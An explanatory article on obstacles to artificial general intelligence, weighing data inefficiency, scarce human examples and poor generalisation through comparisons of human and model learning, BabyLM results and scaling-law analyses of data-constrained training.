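# Obstacles to artificial general intelligence: data inefficiency, scarce human examples and poor generalisation

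## What the obstacles are and what it would take to rank them

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches a well-educated adult across the full range of cognitive tasks. Most arguments about how soon it will arrive are about whether larger models and more training will be enough for large language models, programs that learn to write by predicting text, to reach it. In *AI won’t achieve general intelligence through scaling*, a November post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Yarrow Bouchard (2025) argued that they would not be enough and put the chance of AGI before the end of 2032 well below one in a thousand. In the comments, Bouchard reduced the case to five obstacles: limits on computing power, the inability to learn from video, a lack of human examples for most skills, a need for too much data, and poor generalisation.

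A commenter called Matrice replied that all of these except the video one "boil down to" models having to "learn once and for all through training on collected datasets". On this view, a system that kept learning wherever it was deployed would avoid all four obstacles. Bouchard answered that none of the five came down to that, least of all the limit on computing power. A system could keep learning for ever and still need just as much data for each new thing, and still fail on unfamiliar problems. Continual learning also wouldn't supply data that nobody has recorded, or the money for more chips.

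Matrice was not persuaded, and argued that continual learning means picking up varied skills from private information and adjusting to change from very little data. The disagreement is partly about definitions. Bouchard uses "continual learning" narrowly, for learning new tasks in sequence without losing the old ones, while Matrice includes learning them quickly. There is some support for the wider definition in Bouchard's own post, where the fourth reason is less about quantities of data than about adapting fast when circumstances change. But the disagreement matters, because if Matrice is right, one advance would remove most of the obstacles on the list, and it makes little sense to rank them separately.

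### The five obstacles

1. Computing power is limited. Larger models and longer training need more chips and electricity, and Bouchard holds that the growth of recent years cannot physically continue.
2. Models learn badly from video. A word carries meaning and a model can put a probability on each possible next word, whereas, as Bouchard explains in a follow-up post, *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* (2025), a single pixel means nothing and the possible next frames are too many to handle.
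3. Most skills have left few recorded examples. The internet holds an unusual abundance of text, but almost no psychotherapy sessions or closed-door negotiations, and few films of people using obscure factory tools.
4. Models need far more data than people do to reach the same skill. Bouchard's example is a system that, by a deliberately generous estimate, took over 2,500 times as much practice at the video game StarCraft II as a human professional.
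5. Models generalise poorly, meaning that they do badly on problems that differ in kind from their training data. Bouchard sees little sign that making them larger helps.

Later results have undercut Bouchard's main evidence for the last point. Bouchard asked why no language model had produced a correct and novel idea in any scientific field. Since then, AI systems have proved that the equations of fluid flow can break down under an outside force. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, list this result among the kinds of work that may soon require few resources. AI has refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a central assumption about how hard certain logic problems are. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) that the refutation came with a machine-checked proof and that researchers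 posted simpler proofs within days. AI systems have also proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture about quantum computers. Scott Aaronson, one of the two people it is named after, says in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (November 2026) that human experts have gone through the proof and understood it. The obstacle may still be real, but showing that now requires a different argument.

### How a current model is made and used

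A language model reads and writes tokens, units of text that are on average somewhat shorter than a word. What it has learned is stored in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. In the first stage, pre-training, the model works through a very large body of human text and gives a probability to every possible next token at each point. The training program then shifts the weights slightly so that the true next token would have received a higher probability. The aim is to lower the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the true next token, and a perfect predictor would score zero. People collected the dataset beforehand, and nothing the model does adds to it.

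The next stage of training is imitation. People write good answers to requests or record themselves carrying out a task, and the model trains on these demonstrations using the same prediction rule. The shortage of human examples affects this stage most directly, because someone has to do the task well before a model can copy it.

In reinforcement learning (RL), the model makes many attempts at a problem, each attempt receives a score, and the training program makes the choices in the better attempts more likely. This is easiest where the reward is verifiable, meaning that a program can compute it, for example by running tests on code or checking a proof. Nobody has to show the model how to succeed, and the attempts supply the data, so Matrice's phrase "collected datasets" describes the earlier stages of training better than this one. Genewein and colleagues report that the later stages, which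 often consist of synthetic RL tasks and carefully selected data, have over the last year begun to use as much computing power as pre-training, and even more.

Developers usually leave the model's weights fixed after release. The model can still reason at length before it answers, search the web and run other programs. It can also pick up a task from material in its input, which researchers call in-context learning. If a user pastes in the rules of an invented card game, the model can play it, but its weights do not change. A new conversation starts without the rules unless a person or software supplies them again. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025), which Matrice cited against Bouchard, compares this condition to amnesia.

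Genewein and colleagues describe a relatively broad consensus, which Bouchard shares, that this recipe will not reach human-level AGI as it stands. They list continual learning, better working memory and sound decision-making in interactive settings among the missing parts. Unlike Bouchard, they see these as evolutions of the present approach, which a very large research community is already working on, and think the approach could become AGI by gaining components rather than being replaced.

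### Definitions of AGI and the rankings they imply

Which obstacle looks worst depends a good deal on how one defines general intelligence. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) use a well-educated adult as the standard and divide the mind into ten abilities, based on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists derived from over a century of statistical work on ability tests. Each ability counts for 10% of the total score, and 100% means AGI. They scored two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025.

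| Ability (10% each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

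The scores are more than a year old and are a poor guide to the best models of December 2026, but the scale is still useful for showing which weaknesses lose marks. The largest gap in 2025 was long-term memory storage, the ability to retain what one learns from recent experience, which is close to what Matrice had in mind. Models also lose marks for two of Bouchard's five obstacles. Weakness with video shows up under visual processing and working memory. Poor generalisation falls mainly under on-the-spot reasoning, where GPT-5 lost two points on finding the rule behind a pattern and one on working out an unstated sorting rule from feedback. The other three obstacles barely affect the scores, because no item measures how much data or computing power a model needed to acquire a skill, and Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately leave out physical skills and specialised professional know-how,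 such as a psychotherapist's.

Adding up the points is a crude way to rank the gaps. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system scoring 90% overall but zero on memory storage would still be badly impaired. Khoja, who helped write the definition, and Hiscott instead sort the gaps by the kind of research needed to close them: business-as-usual engineering, a "standard breakthrough" on the scale of the first reasoning models of 2024, or a paradigm shift on the scale of the pre-trained transformer, the network design behind today's language models. They think only memory storage needs a standard breakthrough and that ordinary engineering can close the other gaps. Khoja therefore gave even odds that a company would release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028.

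Scores for some abilities have been rising. On part of SPACE, a test of spatial reasoning, they rose from 43.8% for a model from May 2024 to 70.8% for GPT-5 in August 2025, against a human average of 88.9%. There is no such trend to cite for judging whether a filmed event was physically possible, where the best models did only slightly better than chance. The article's prediction that this will improve rests largely on the idea that progress in one ability tends to lift the rest. That may well be right, but it is weaker evidence than a rising score.

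Bouchard objects to the whole procedure because a test that reveals an ability in a person does not necessarily reveal the same ability in a machine. GPT-4, for example, scored above 100 on an IQ test in 2023 but was not an AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues partly answer this objection. They usually treat success on a particular dataset as necessary but not sufficient, and they advise testers to reword questions in case a model has trained on them. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the definition also leaves open whether it is enough for a system to perform when prompted.

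The worry about test scores has an older and more exact form in Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have learned it, and the skill is good evidence of a general power to learn. A chess program's skill is evidence mostly about its programmers. Given unlimited data or unlimited built-in knowledge, developers can "buy" as much skill as they like at a known task. Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills over some range of tasks, taking into account its priors (what it knew at the start), its experience and how far the tasks demand generalisation. The last of these has a formula:

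GD = H(S | T) / H(S)

Here S is the shortest program that performs well enough on the test, and T is the shortest program that performs best on the training examples. H(S) is the length of S, and H(S | T) is the length of the shortest program that produces S when given T. The generalisation difficulty GD is near 0 if the training solution works on the test almost unchanged, and near 1 if S must be written almost from scratch. No general procedure can compute these lengths exactly, so the formula defines the idea precisely but doesn't provide a ready-made test.

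This definition changes the ranking. Data inefficiency and poor generalisation become what a measure of intelligence is supposed to capture, rather than two items on a list of five. The shortage of human examples becomes a symptom of data inefficiency, since it hurts only a learner that needs many of them. More computing power helps only if it makes the learner more efficient, not if it just lets developers feed in more data. The basic scheme leaves out memory storage, the worst gap in the table above, because Chollet assumes for simplicity that the system starts blank on each new task, though he notes that the scheme could be extended to lifelong learning.

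Some researchers would drop general intelligence as a goal. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder, Yann LeCun and colleagues, 2026) argues that human intelligence is not general. People are good at what evolution needed them to be good at, and even Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the greatest chess player ever, plays poorly compared with computers. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had objected that this argument confuses general with universal intelligence, and that a brain can in principle learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. The paper replies that, under real limits on these resources, people can handle only a small fraction of possible problems. It proposes building systems that can adapt to outperform people at any human task and to do useful tasks that people cannot, and measuring these systems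 by how fast they acquire new skills.

This puts speed of learning first, much as Chollet's definition does, and makes breadth less important, because a collection of specialists would do. It also makes video more important, since Goldfeder and colleagues expect fast adaptation to depend on world models, which are learned models that predict how a situation will change. But speed can be measured by time or by the amount of experience used. A system that gets through a thousand years of simulated practice in a fortnight learns quickly but uses experience inefficiently, and Bouchard's complaint is only about the inefficiency.

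### Four questions for each obstacle

Ranking the obstacles therefore requires measuring the size of each gap between people and machines, using the same units for both. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) states that on most tasks current systems need several orders of magnitude (factors of ten) more experience than people. Such a comparison can be no more accurate than its count of what a person has experienced.

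Ranking the obstacles also requires knowing whether present methods are closing the gap. A large gap that halves every year is less of an obstacle than a modest one that has not shrunk. The same paper finds the data gap narrowing in some domains and widening in others, with no agreed theory of what closes it, so a single trend line for "data efficiency" would probably mislead.

Ranking an obstacle also requires asking whether something else can substitute for what is missing. Genewein and colleagues list possible remedies for each bottleneck they discuss. For a shortage of training data, they list synthetic data, simulation, self-play (in which a system practises against itself) and RL. Hendrycks and colleagues use the term "capability contortions" for using a strength to cover for a weakness, as when developers put a whole body of code into a model's input because the model cannot remember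 it. They argue that this is expensive and fails on tasks that require days or weeks of accumulated context.

Finally, whether AGI requires closing the gap at all depends on how AGI is defined. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* includes learning from limited data and generalising beyond the training data among the problems that any plausible AGI must solve. Requiring an AGI to learn from limited data is close to assuming Chollet's definition. A model that reached the abilities of an educated adult by reading most of the internet would satisfy much of the scale that Hendrycks and colleagues propose, however inefficiently it learned. Genewein and colleagues set a lower bar, the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks, so a system could fail a few tasks outright and still qualify.

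The obstacles interact, so their effects cannot simply be added together. Needing a thousand times as much data as a person may matter little in programming, where a computer can generate and mark millions of exercises, but it could be decisive in psychotherapy, where practice comes one client at a time and nobody can compute a score.

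## How to compare the data people and models need

When someone says that people learn a thousand or a million times more efficiently than machines, the number comes from a division. The person making the claim has to choose a skill, a unit for counting experience, a starting point for each learner and a level of performance that both must reach. Then comes the arithmetic:

ratio = experience the machine needs / experience the person needs

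The usual examples are language, StarCraft II and driving. In all three, a reasonable change to one of the choices behind the comparison can change the result by a factor of ten or more.

### Language

In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (June 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel estimates that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour, or some 200 million tokens by adulthood. Frontier models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. Ten trillion is 50,000 times the human figure and a hundred trillion is 500,000 times, so Patel's summary, close to a millionfold, is towards the top of the range. The open models Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3, whose developers have disclosed the size of their training sets, used about 15 and 36 trillion tokens, or 75,000 and 180,000 times the human figure.

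The person and the model don't end up at the same level, though. The person is fluent in one or two languages and has a school-leaver's knowledge, while the model can write in dozens of languages and answer questions about tax law and organic chemistry. Some of those trillions of tokens went towards breadth that no person has. A commenter on Patel's essay adds that people would do far worse than language models at predicting the next token, so prediction error is a poor standard for comparing them.

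The comparison is easier for a narrower skill such as grammar. Studies cited in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) report that children handle grammar much as adults do by the age of five, after hearing about 50 million words. *AI Learning Efficiency*, a page on Wellesley College's computer science site, calculates a maximum of 105 million words by age four, assuming 100 words a minute for twelve hours a day, and suggests that the real number is ten to a hundred times lower. These figures count the words children hear, which may be more than they need. The Transmitter's *The BabyLM Challenge* reports that cultures differ widely in how much adults talk to small children, with little or no effect on how fast the children learn to speak.

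The choice of unit matters even more. Children see, hear and handle things while they learn what words mean, and Patel accepts that counting all of this would raise a person's total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens, which lowers the ratio to between 100 and 10,000. Counting in bits can even make the person's total larger than the model's. Koch and colleagues estimated in 2006, from recordings of guinea-pig retinas, that a human eye sends the brain about 10 million bits a second. A child is awake for roughly 200 million seconds before the age of twelve, so the total is about 2.4 × 10¹⁵ bits, with a small allowance for the second eye. A training set of 40 trillion tokens, at four bits a token, holds about 1.6 × 10¹⁴ bits, a fifteenth as much. But much of what the eye sends repeats what it sent just before, and a fair count would also include the images and video in the model's training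 data.

Patel responds to the sensory argument by saying that blind and deaf people miss much of this data but have the same general intelligence as everyone else. Patel cites no studies, but the point about blindness is hard to refute. Vision makes up most of the sensory stream by any of these estimates, and people who have never seen still master language and almost everything else that doesn't require sight. The quantity of visual data therefore can't be what makes people learn so well. Sensory experience could still matter, because a blind child moves about, handles objects and hears people talk about what is happening.

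Patel's argument from deafness, that deaf people who sign and read take in far fewer than 200 million tokens, is weaker. Signed languages are full languages, and a child who grows up among fluent signers isn't short of linguistic input. Deaf children who get little language of any kind in their early years often have lasting difficulties with language. People seem to cope much better with losing a lot of sensory data than with losing language, which is a reason to measure data in words rather than raw bits.

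### StarCraft II

AlphaStar, a StarCraft II program that DeepMind finished in 2019, is old, but its training is unusually well documented. In *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling*, Bouchard got the ratio of over 2,500 by dividing AlphaStar's 60,000 years of self-play by 23 years of play for a human professional. The 23 years is the total playing time of someone who turns professional at 35 after playing sixteen hours a day since birth. StarCraft II only came out in 2010, so nobody could have done this. A professional who had practised eight hours a day for five years would have played for about 1.7 years in total.

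The 60,000 years also look too high. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes a league of twelve agents that trained for 44 days against each other and their own past versions. Three were the main agents, one for each of the game's races, and the other nine were there to find weaknesses. The published training speeds imply about 13,300 years of play for the whole league, or 1,100 for each agent. The agents in an earlier version, which beat professionals in short matches, had each played for up to 200 years, according to a January 2019 report by HEXUS, a technology news site.

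| AlphaStar's practice | Against 23 human years | Against 1.7 human years |
|---|---|---|
| 60,000 years (Bouchard) | 2,600 | 36,000 |
| 13,300 years (whole league) | 580 | 8,000 |
| 1,100 years (one agent) | 48 | 660 |
| 200 years (one agent, January 2019) | 9 | 120 |

Whether to count one agent's practice or the whole league's is debatable. A main agent couldn't have become so good without the other eleven, but human professionals also learn from their opponents, and nobody counts the opponents' practice as part of the professionals' own.

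The level of performance also makes a large difference. Before any self-play, AlphaStar learned to imitate about 971,000 recorded human games, or roughly 18 years of play, and this alone put it above 84% of ranked players. After 27 days in the league it was in the top 0.5%, and after another 17 days it was in the top 0.15%. Almost all of its practice therefore went into getting from good amateur to the very top. If a person needs a thousand hours to overtake 84% of players, which is only a guess, AlphaStar used about 160 times as much play to reach that level.

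AlphaStar also depended on those human games. In a shortened version of the training, Vinyals and colleagues tested an agent that had no human data. It reached a rating of 149, compared with 1,540 for an agent that used all the human data. We therefore can't calculate a ratio between the data a model and a person need to reach grandmaster level from scratch, because the agent without human data never came close to that level.

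Even when a model and a person have the same rating, they may not be equally skilled. Bouchard repeats a conjecture by top players that AlphaStar's win rate levelled off because the few hundred grandmasters in each region kept meeting it and learned how to beat it. Vinyals and colleagues had AlphaStar play under anonymous accounts, and acknowledge that this did not measure how well it would do against opponents who played it repeatedly.

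### Driving

A teenager can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice, which at 30 miles an hour is 600 miles. By 2026 Waymo's driverless cars had covered around 200 million miles on public roads, about 330,000 times as far, and Tesla's customers had driven about 10 billion miles with the company's supervised self-driving software switched on, about 17 million times as far. Mileage is a poor measure of training data, however, because a company may discard most of its routine footage, and both companies also train their software in simulation.

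The teenager has also had sixteen years of seeing, moving and judging distances, or roughly 90,000 waking hours. Patel allows for this and still puts the gap at a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 or more. Measured against those hours, Tesla's road mileage alone gives a ratio of about 3,700, which fits Patel's range, but Waymo's gives only about 75. Robotaxis also have to meet a higher standard, because they must be safe with nobody at the wheel, whereas teenagers can pass a driving test and still go on to have many accidents. And the software has to run on a computer small enough to fit in the car, which limits the size of the network and probably increases the amount of data it needs.

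There is good evidence that earlier experience explains much of why people need so little data. In 2018 Dubey and colleagues disguised familiar things in a simple platform game, such as ladders, spikes and keys. People who had finished the original in under two minutes needed more than twenty for a version that hid the objects, and their exploration became close to random. A learning program that started without expectations about these things was largely unaffected by most of the changes. Some defenders of deep learning conclude that most of the gap comes from comparing experienced people with untrained networks, and that bigger networks, learned world models and other known techniques can close most of what remains.

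The first part of that argument is a persuasive account of where the human advantage comes from, but the advantage remains. No existing general-purpose learning program can train on the equivalent of sixteen years of video games, films and books and then learn to drive in 20 hours. Such a program would have given Waymo and Tesla a much easier route than the one they took. Perhaps one would work but is too large for present hardware. Until someone builds it, the teenager's ability to turn general experience into a new skill so quickly remains unexplained.

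### What evolution supplied

A similar reply goes further back and treats billions of years of evolution as the human equivalent of pre-training. Patel answers that the genome is too small to hold what a trained network holds. The genome has about 3 billion base pairs, and each carries two bits because it is one of four kinds, so the total is about 750 megabytes, not the 3 gigabytes Patel gives. *AI Learning Efficiency* puts it at about 700 megabytes. The smaller size strengthens Patel's argument, since the weights of a frontier model take up terabytes. *AI Learning Efficiency* also points out that genes don't vary with the language a child grows up speaking, so anything they store about language would have to apply to every language.

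This rules out the idea that babies are born with something like a trained model's weights, but evolution may still have contributed a lot. Seven hundred megabytes is ample for a learning procedure, a plan for wiring the brain, and drives such as curiosity that steer a child towards useful experience. Patel thinks evolution probably supplied the settings and goals of learning, while the equivalent of training the weights happens within each lifetime. Chollet would count these settings and goals among a person's priors. For AI developers, though, the source of people's efficiency makes little practical difference. Even if people learn quickly because evolution produced a good learning procedure, developers still have to find one themselves or use more data.

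### Models trained on a child's share of text

Researchers can also fix the amount of data and compare the results, as the BabyLM competition has done since 2023. Its organisers limit entrants to 100 million words in one track and 10 million in another, and have added a track for English, Dutch and Chinese (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026, *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*). The main grammar test, BLiMP, pairs each correct sentence with one that contains a single grammatical error. A model gets a pair right if it gives the correct sentence a higher probability, so guessing scores 50%.

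Bazin and colleagues reviewed results from the first three competitions and related work. The best model scored 81% after training on 10 million words and 86% after 100 million, compared with roughly 90% for individual people and 96% for people's pooled judgements. Most of the learning happened within the first 10 million words. Models do worse on rarer constructions. A small model trained on 10 million words scored 65% on a test of the cases linguists cite to argue that children must be born with some knowledge of grammar, and models scored barely above chance on forming questions, whatever text they were trained on.

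Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, found that some entries were comparable on BLiMP to a 70-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama, which had trained on trillions of tokens. For recognising ordinary grammatical sentences as well as a large language model does, a ratio of tens of thousands between the data models and people need is therefore far too high, because 100 million words is only about twice what a five-year-old has heard.

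Charpentier and colleagues report that the entries did worse than both Llama and people on a set of language-understanding tasks, and that models trained on 100 million words were well behind children at detecting when a speaker breaks the usual rules of conversation. The organisers also wanted to test models by giving them instructions and examples in the input, but the models had been trained on too little text for this to work reliably. Earlier research had found that the internal mechanism behind in-context learning appears only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. Learning quickly from a few examples therefore seems to need at least ten times as much language as a person encounters by adulthood.

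The 2026 results show the same split. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) lists the leading entries in the 10-million-word track as of 8 September. Their scores ranged from 67% to 73% on BLiMP, and from 17% to 29% on a test of tracking where objects are after someone moves them. That test offered five answers in the 2025 edition, so guessing would score about 20% if the format is unchanged. Scores on everyday physical knowledge ranged from 36% to 41%, where guessing scores 37.5%. An autonomous AI research system developed the leading entry, but its second model scored only 0.23 points higher overall than its first, 42.25 compared with 42.02.

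*Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Brasoveanu, Takmaz and Dotlačil, 2026) describes a model that ranked sixth of 55 in the 100-million-word track at the time of writing. The model has a separate mechanism for representing relations between words, partly because seven-month-old infants can apply an abstract pattern to sounds they have never heard. In the paper's smaller-scale experiments, this mechanism improved grammar more than changing the training objective did. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) reports that the best multilingual scores at the time of writing were similar across languages, at 81% for English, 82% for Dutch and 79% for Chinese, each on its own grammar test.

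BabyLM matches models to children only roughly. Since 2025 its rules have let a model go through its text ten times, so a model trained on 100 million words can see a billion, whereas a child hears most sentences once. Bazin and colleagues object to this. They also note that models do about equally well whether they train on Wikipedia or on transcripts of talk with children, and take this as a sign that models learn differently from children. Other differences put the models at a disadvantage. The text-only models never see or touch anything, and most entrants have small budgets, so a better-funded laboratory might get better results. Still, BabyLM controls the amount of text more tightly than the comparisons behind any of the ratios above. Its results suggest that a model given as many words as a child hears can learn most everyday grammar but very little about what the sentences describe.

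### Learning one more skill

All these comparisons involve training a network from scratch or nearly so. But a developer who wants a model to draft contracts starts with one already trained on much of the internet, which is more like an educated adult learning a new job. Patel argues that the gap is still very large in this case. Developers hire hundreds of experts to write example answers and marking schemes for each skill, whereas a person needs far fewer teachers to learn another programming language. In reinforcement learning, a model may make hundreds or thousands of attempts at a single task that a student would practise once or twice.

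Patel's evidence for this is indirect. It comes mainly from the billions of dollars that data companies such as Mercor and Surge earn each year, and from their job listings, in which one kind of specialist turns old documents into polished Word files. Developers may hire hundreds of experts because their product must handle odd requests from millions of customers, a higher standard than one competent employee has to meet. A model's own attempts also require only computing power, so counting them together with an expert's examples obscures how many of those scarce examples the model needs. And frontier models can often use an unfamiliar programming interface correctly after reading its documentation once, so they match or outperform people on that kind of task.

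A better measurement would start with a pre-trained model and an educated adult who both lack the skill. It would separately count the worked examples and the practice attempts that each needs to pass the same unseen test. Job listings don't contain these counts, so the ratio for an added skill is much less certain than the ratio for words read since birth.

The amount of data a model needs to learn an added skill matters more for AGI than the amount it needs for pre-training. Developers pay for pre-training once and, as Patel points out, can spread the cost over billions of uses, so needing 100,000 times as much text as a person is affordable as long as the text exists. Each added skill is a new expense, and many jobs consist of skills that few people have and nobody has written down. A model that needs a thousand examples of each skill can learn to process insurance claims, but it can't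 learn a procedure that one factory introduced last month and has carried out six times.

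## How much data better training and larger models can save

The ratios between models and people are for models trained in the usual way, on as much text as a developer can collect, with little of it repeated. Developers had no strong reason to use less text while it was easier to get than computing power. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that the text on the web grows by about 3% a year, while the computing power spent on pre-training grows fourfold each year. At those rates, five years would bring about 16% more text and a thousand times as much computing power. Researchers have therefore begun to ask how far extra computing power can substitute for extra text.

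### How much text there is

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, June 2024) gives the best estimate of the supply, about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text written by people. This figure is adjusted for quality and for the value of training on the same text more than once. Epoch AI, the research group that published the estimate, gives a 90% confidence interval of 100 to 1,000 trillion. For comparison, FineWeb, a large public collection of cleaned web text, holds 18.5 trillion tokens according to *Repetition Mismatch* (2026), and Qwen 3 was trained on about 36 trillion.

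Developers who want the best model for a given amount of computing power usually increase the model's size and its training text at about the same rate, so four times the computing power requires roughly twice the text. A developer who started from Qwen 3's 36 trillion tokens in 2025 and doubled the amount every year would reach the full stock of 300 trillion in about three years. Villalobos and colleagues expected developers to use up that stock between 2026 and 2032.

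### What size alone could save

A larger model learns more from the same text. The usual way to estimate how much more is the Chinchilla law, a scaling law that Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2022 and named after one of their models:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, the average of −log p that pre-training is designed to lower. N is the number of weights, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants fitted to the results of many training runs. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026) explains the first term as the loss that nobody can remove, because the next word is never fully predictable, the second as the loss due to the model being too small, and the third as the loss due to its having too little text.

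Training takes computing power proportional to N × D. At the best split of a fixed budget, making the model 1% smaller and the dataset 1% larger leaves the loss unchanged, which requires

α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

The size term is then β/α times the data term, and the removable loss, L − E, is (1 + β/α) × B/D^β. An infinitely large model has no size term, so with a smaller dataset D′ its removable loss is just B/D′^β. Setting the two equal gives the saving:

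D/D′ = (1 + β/α)^(1/β)

With the original exponents, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, an infinitely large model needs about 8.5 times less text than one of the best size. In 2024 Besiroglu and colleagues refitted the law to the original results and found α ≈ 0.35 and β ≈ 0.37, which reduces the saving to 7.1 times. Most of the saving comes from the first tenfold increase in size. With the original exponents, a model ten times larger than the best size needs 3.7 times less text, and one a hundred times larger needs 6 times less.

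The calculation assumes that the starting model is the best size for its budget, but many models are much smaller because small models are cheaper to run. Kim and colleagues say such models are now trained on up to 2,000 tokens per weight, compared with about 20 at the optimum. For a model a hundred times smaller than the optimum, the same formula gives a saving by a factor of about 300, mostly because a very small model uses its text so inefficiently.

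Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the formula to models with up to about 16 billion weights, mostly reading fresh text, so there is good reason to distrust it for an infinite model on a small dataset. Its form is also doubtful when text is scarce. Because it adds the size and data terms separately, it implies that cutting the dataset hurts a small model exactly as much as a large one. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with five model sizes and four amounts of text and found that cutting the dataset hurt large models more. A small model can't absorb everything in the larger dataset anyway, so it loses less when the dataset is cut.

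### Getting more from the same text

Kim and colleagues tested the idea by fixing the text at 200 million tokens and setting no limit on computing power. They first tried larger models and more passes over the text. Beyond a certain point the models overfitted, meaning they memorised the training text and did worse on text they had not seen. A model with 1.4 billion weights ended up worse than one with 600 million.

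The remedy was much stronger weight decay, a standard technique that shrinks every weight slightly towards zero at each training step. A weight stays large only if many examples keep pushing it up, which makes it harder to memorise a sentence that occurs once. The best setting for the largest models was over 30 times the usual one. With this stronger weight decay, loss fell steadily as the models grew, towards a predicted limit of 3.43.

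Kim and colleagues then trained several models separately, with different random starting weights and training data orders, and averaged their outputs. Together, three models of 300 million weights did better than the predicted limit for a single model of any size. One explanation, from earlier theoretical work, is that a single network tends to learn one of several useful clues in the data, and separately trained networks learn different ones. Letting each model overfit a little more than would be best for a single model also helped.

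| Recipe, on 200 million tokens | Best loss | Typical probability given to the true next token |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.75 | 2.4% |
| One model, strong weight decay | 3.43 | 3.2% |
| Many 300-million-weight models, tuned as a group | 3.27 | 3.8% |
| Many very large models | 3.17 | 4.2% |

The first loss was measured, and the other three are extrapolations to unlimited size or unlimited numbers of models. Kim and colleagues estimate that the standard recipe would need 5.17 times as much text to match the loss in the last row. The best group they actually trained, five models of 1.4 billion weights each, did as well as the standard recipe would with 3.75 times as much text.

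In the fitted curves, a fivefold saving in text corresponds to cutting the removable loss by only about a third. That loss is inversely proportional to the amount of text raised to a power of about 0.24, so halving it takes nearly 20 times as much text.

Running many models at once takes a lot of compute, but developers can avoid most of it with distillation, in which one model learns from the output of others. Kim and colleagues had eight 300-million-weight models generate text, then trained a single model of the same size on a mixture of that text and the original text. The single model kept 83% of the gain from using all eight.

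Kim and colleagues also tried the methods on Llama 3.2 3B, which Meta had already trained, by training it further on mathematical text. Eight copies trained on 4 billion tokens averaged 40.6% on three mathematics tests, compared with 39.2% for one copy trained on the full 73 billion, which they report as a 17.5-fold saving. This probably overstates the saving, because the copy trained on the full dataset used the settings of an earlier study, and better settings might well have raised its score too. With only 4 billion tokens, updating the weights after smaller batches of text was enough to raise the score from 30.6% to 34.5%.

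### The cost of rereading

Since text is limited, much of the saving depends on how many times a model can profitably reread it. Lovelace and colleagues trained hundreds of models to measure this and added a penalty to the Chinchilla law. Its simplest form is

L = E + A/N^α + B/(U(1 + R))^β + P × R × N/U

where U is the number of different tokens, R is the number of passes after the first, and P is a fitted constant. Rereading counts as fresh text in the third term, and the last term charges for overfitting, which is worse for large models and small datasets. The more detailed versions of the formula favour larger models and fewer passes than earlier laws do. With 500 million tokens and a fixed amount of computing power, the Chinchilla law recommended 700 million weights and ten passes, which gave a loss of 3.02. The new law recommended 2.2 billion weights and three passes, which gave 2.88.

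Taken literally, the formula implies that the penalty grows without limit as the model gets larger, so an infinitely large model could be trained on its text only once. But P depends on how the model is trained, and strong weight decay reduced it by about 70%. Kim and colleagues also raised the weight decay as their models grew, which is probably why the models kept improving.

Some researchers had hoped for a larger saving from diffusion language models, which learn by filling in randomly hidden tokens instead of predicting text from left to right. Studies in 2025 found that they beat ordinary models when text was scarce. Xu and colleagues reproduced the result with models of 257 million weights trained on 100 million tokens. The diffusion model reached a loss of 3.60 and the ordinary model 3.88. With strong weight decay, the diffusion model reached 3.48 and the ordinary model 3.42. The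 diffusion figures are upper bounds on the loss, so this doesn't show that the ordinary model was better, but most of the reported advantage came from comparing diffusion with a badly regularised ordinary model.

Hiding tokens seems to help a little on its own. When Xu and colleagues added it to the training of well-regularised ordinary models, the gain was equivalent to training on about 1.3 times as much text. In a model with 1.4 billion weights, it also raised accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, but only from 45%, which is below chance, to 55%.

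### The Slowrun contest

The largest savings on ordinary text come from a public contest. Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) gives entrants 100 million tokens from FineWeb, about half of what a person hears and reads by adulthood, and ranks them by loss on unseen text. One track has almost no limit on computing power. In March 2026, a group of models on that track with 18 billion weights in total reached a loss of 3.045. A standard small model would need a billion tokens, ten times as many, to match it. An entry in April lowered the record to 3.001.

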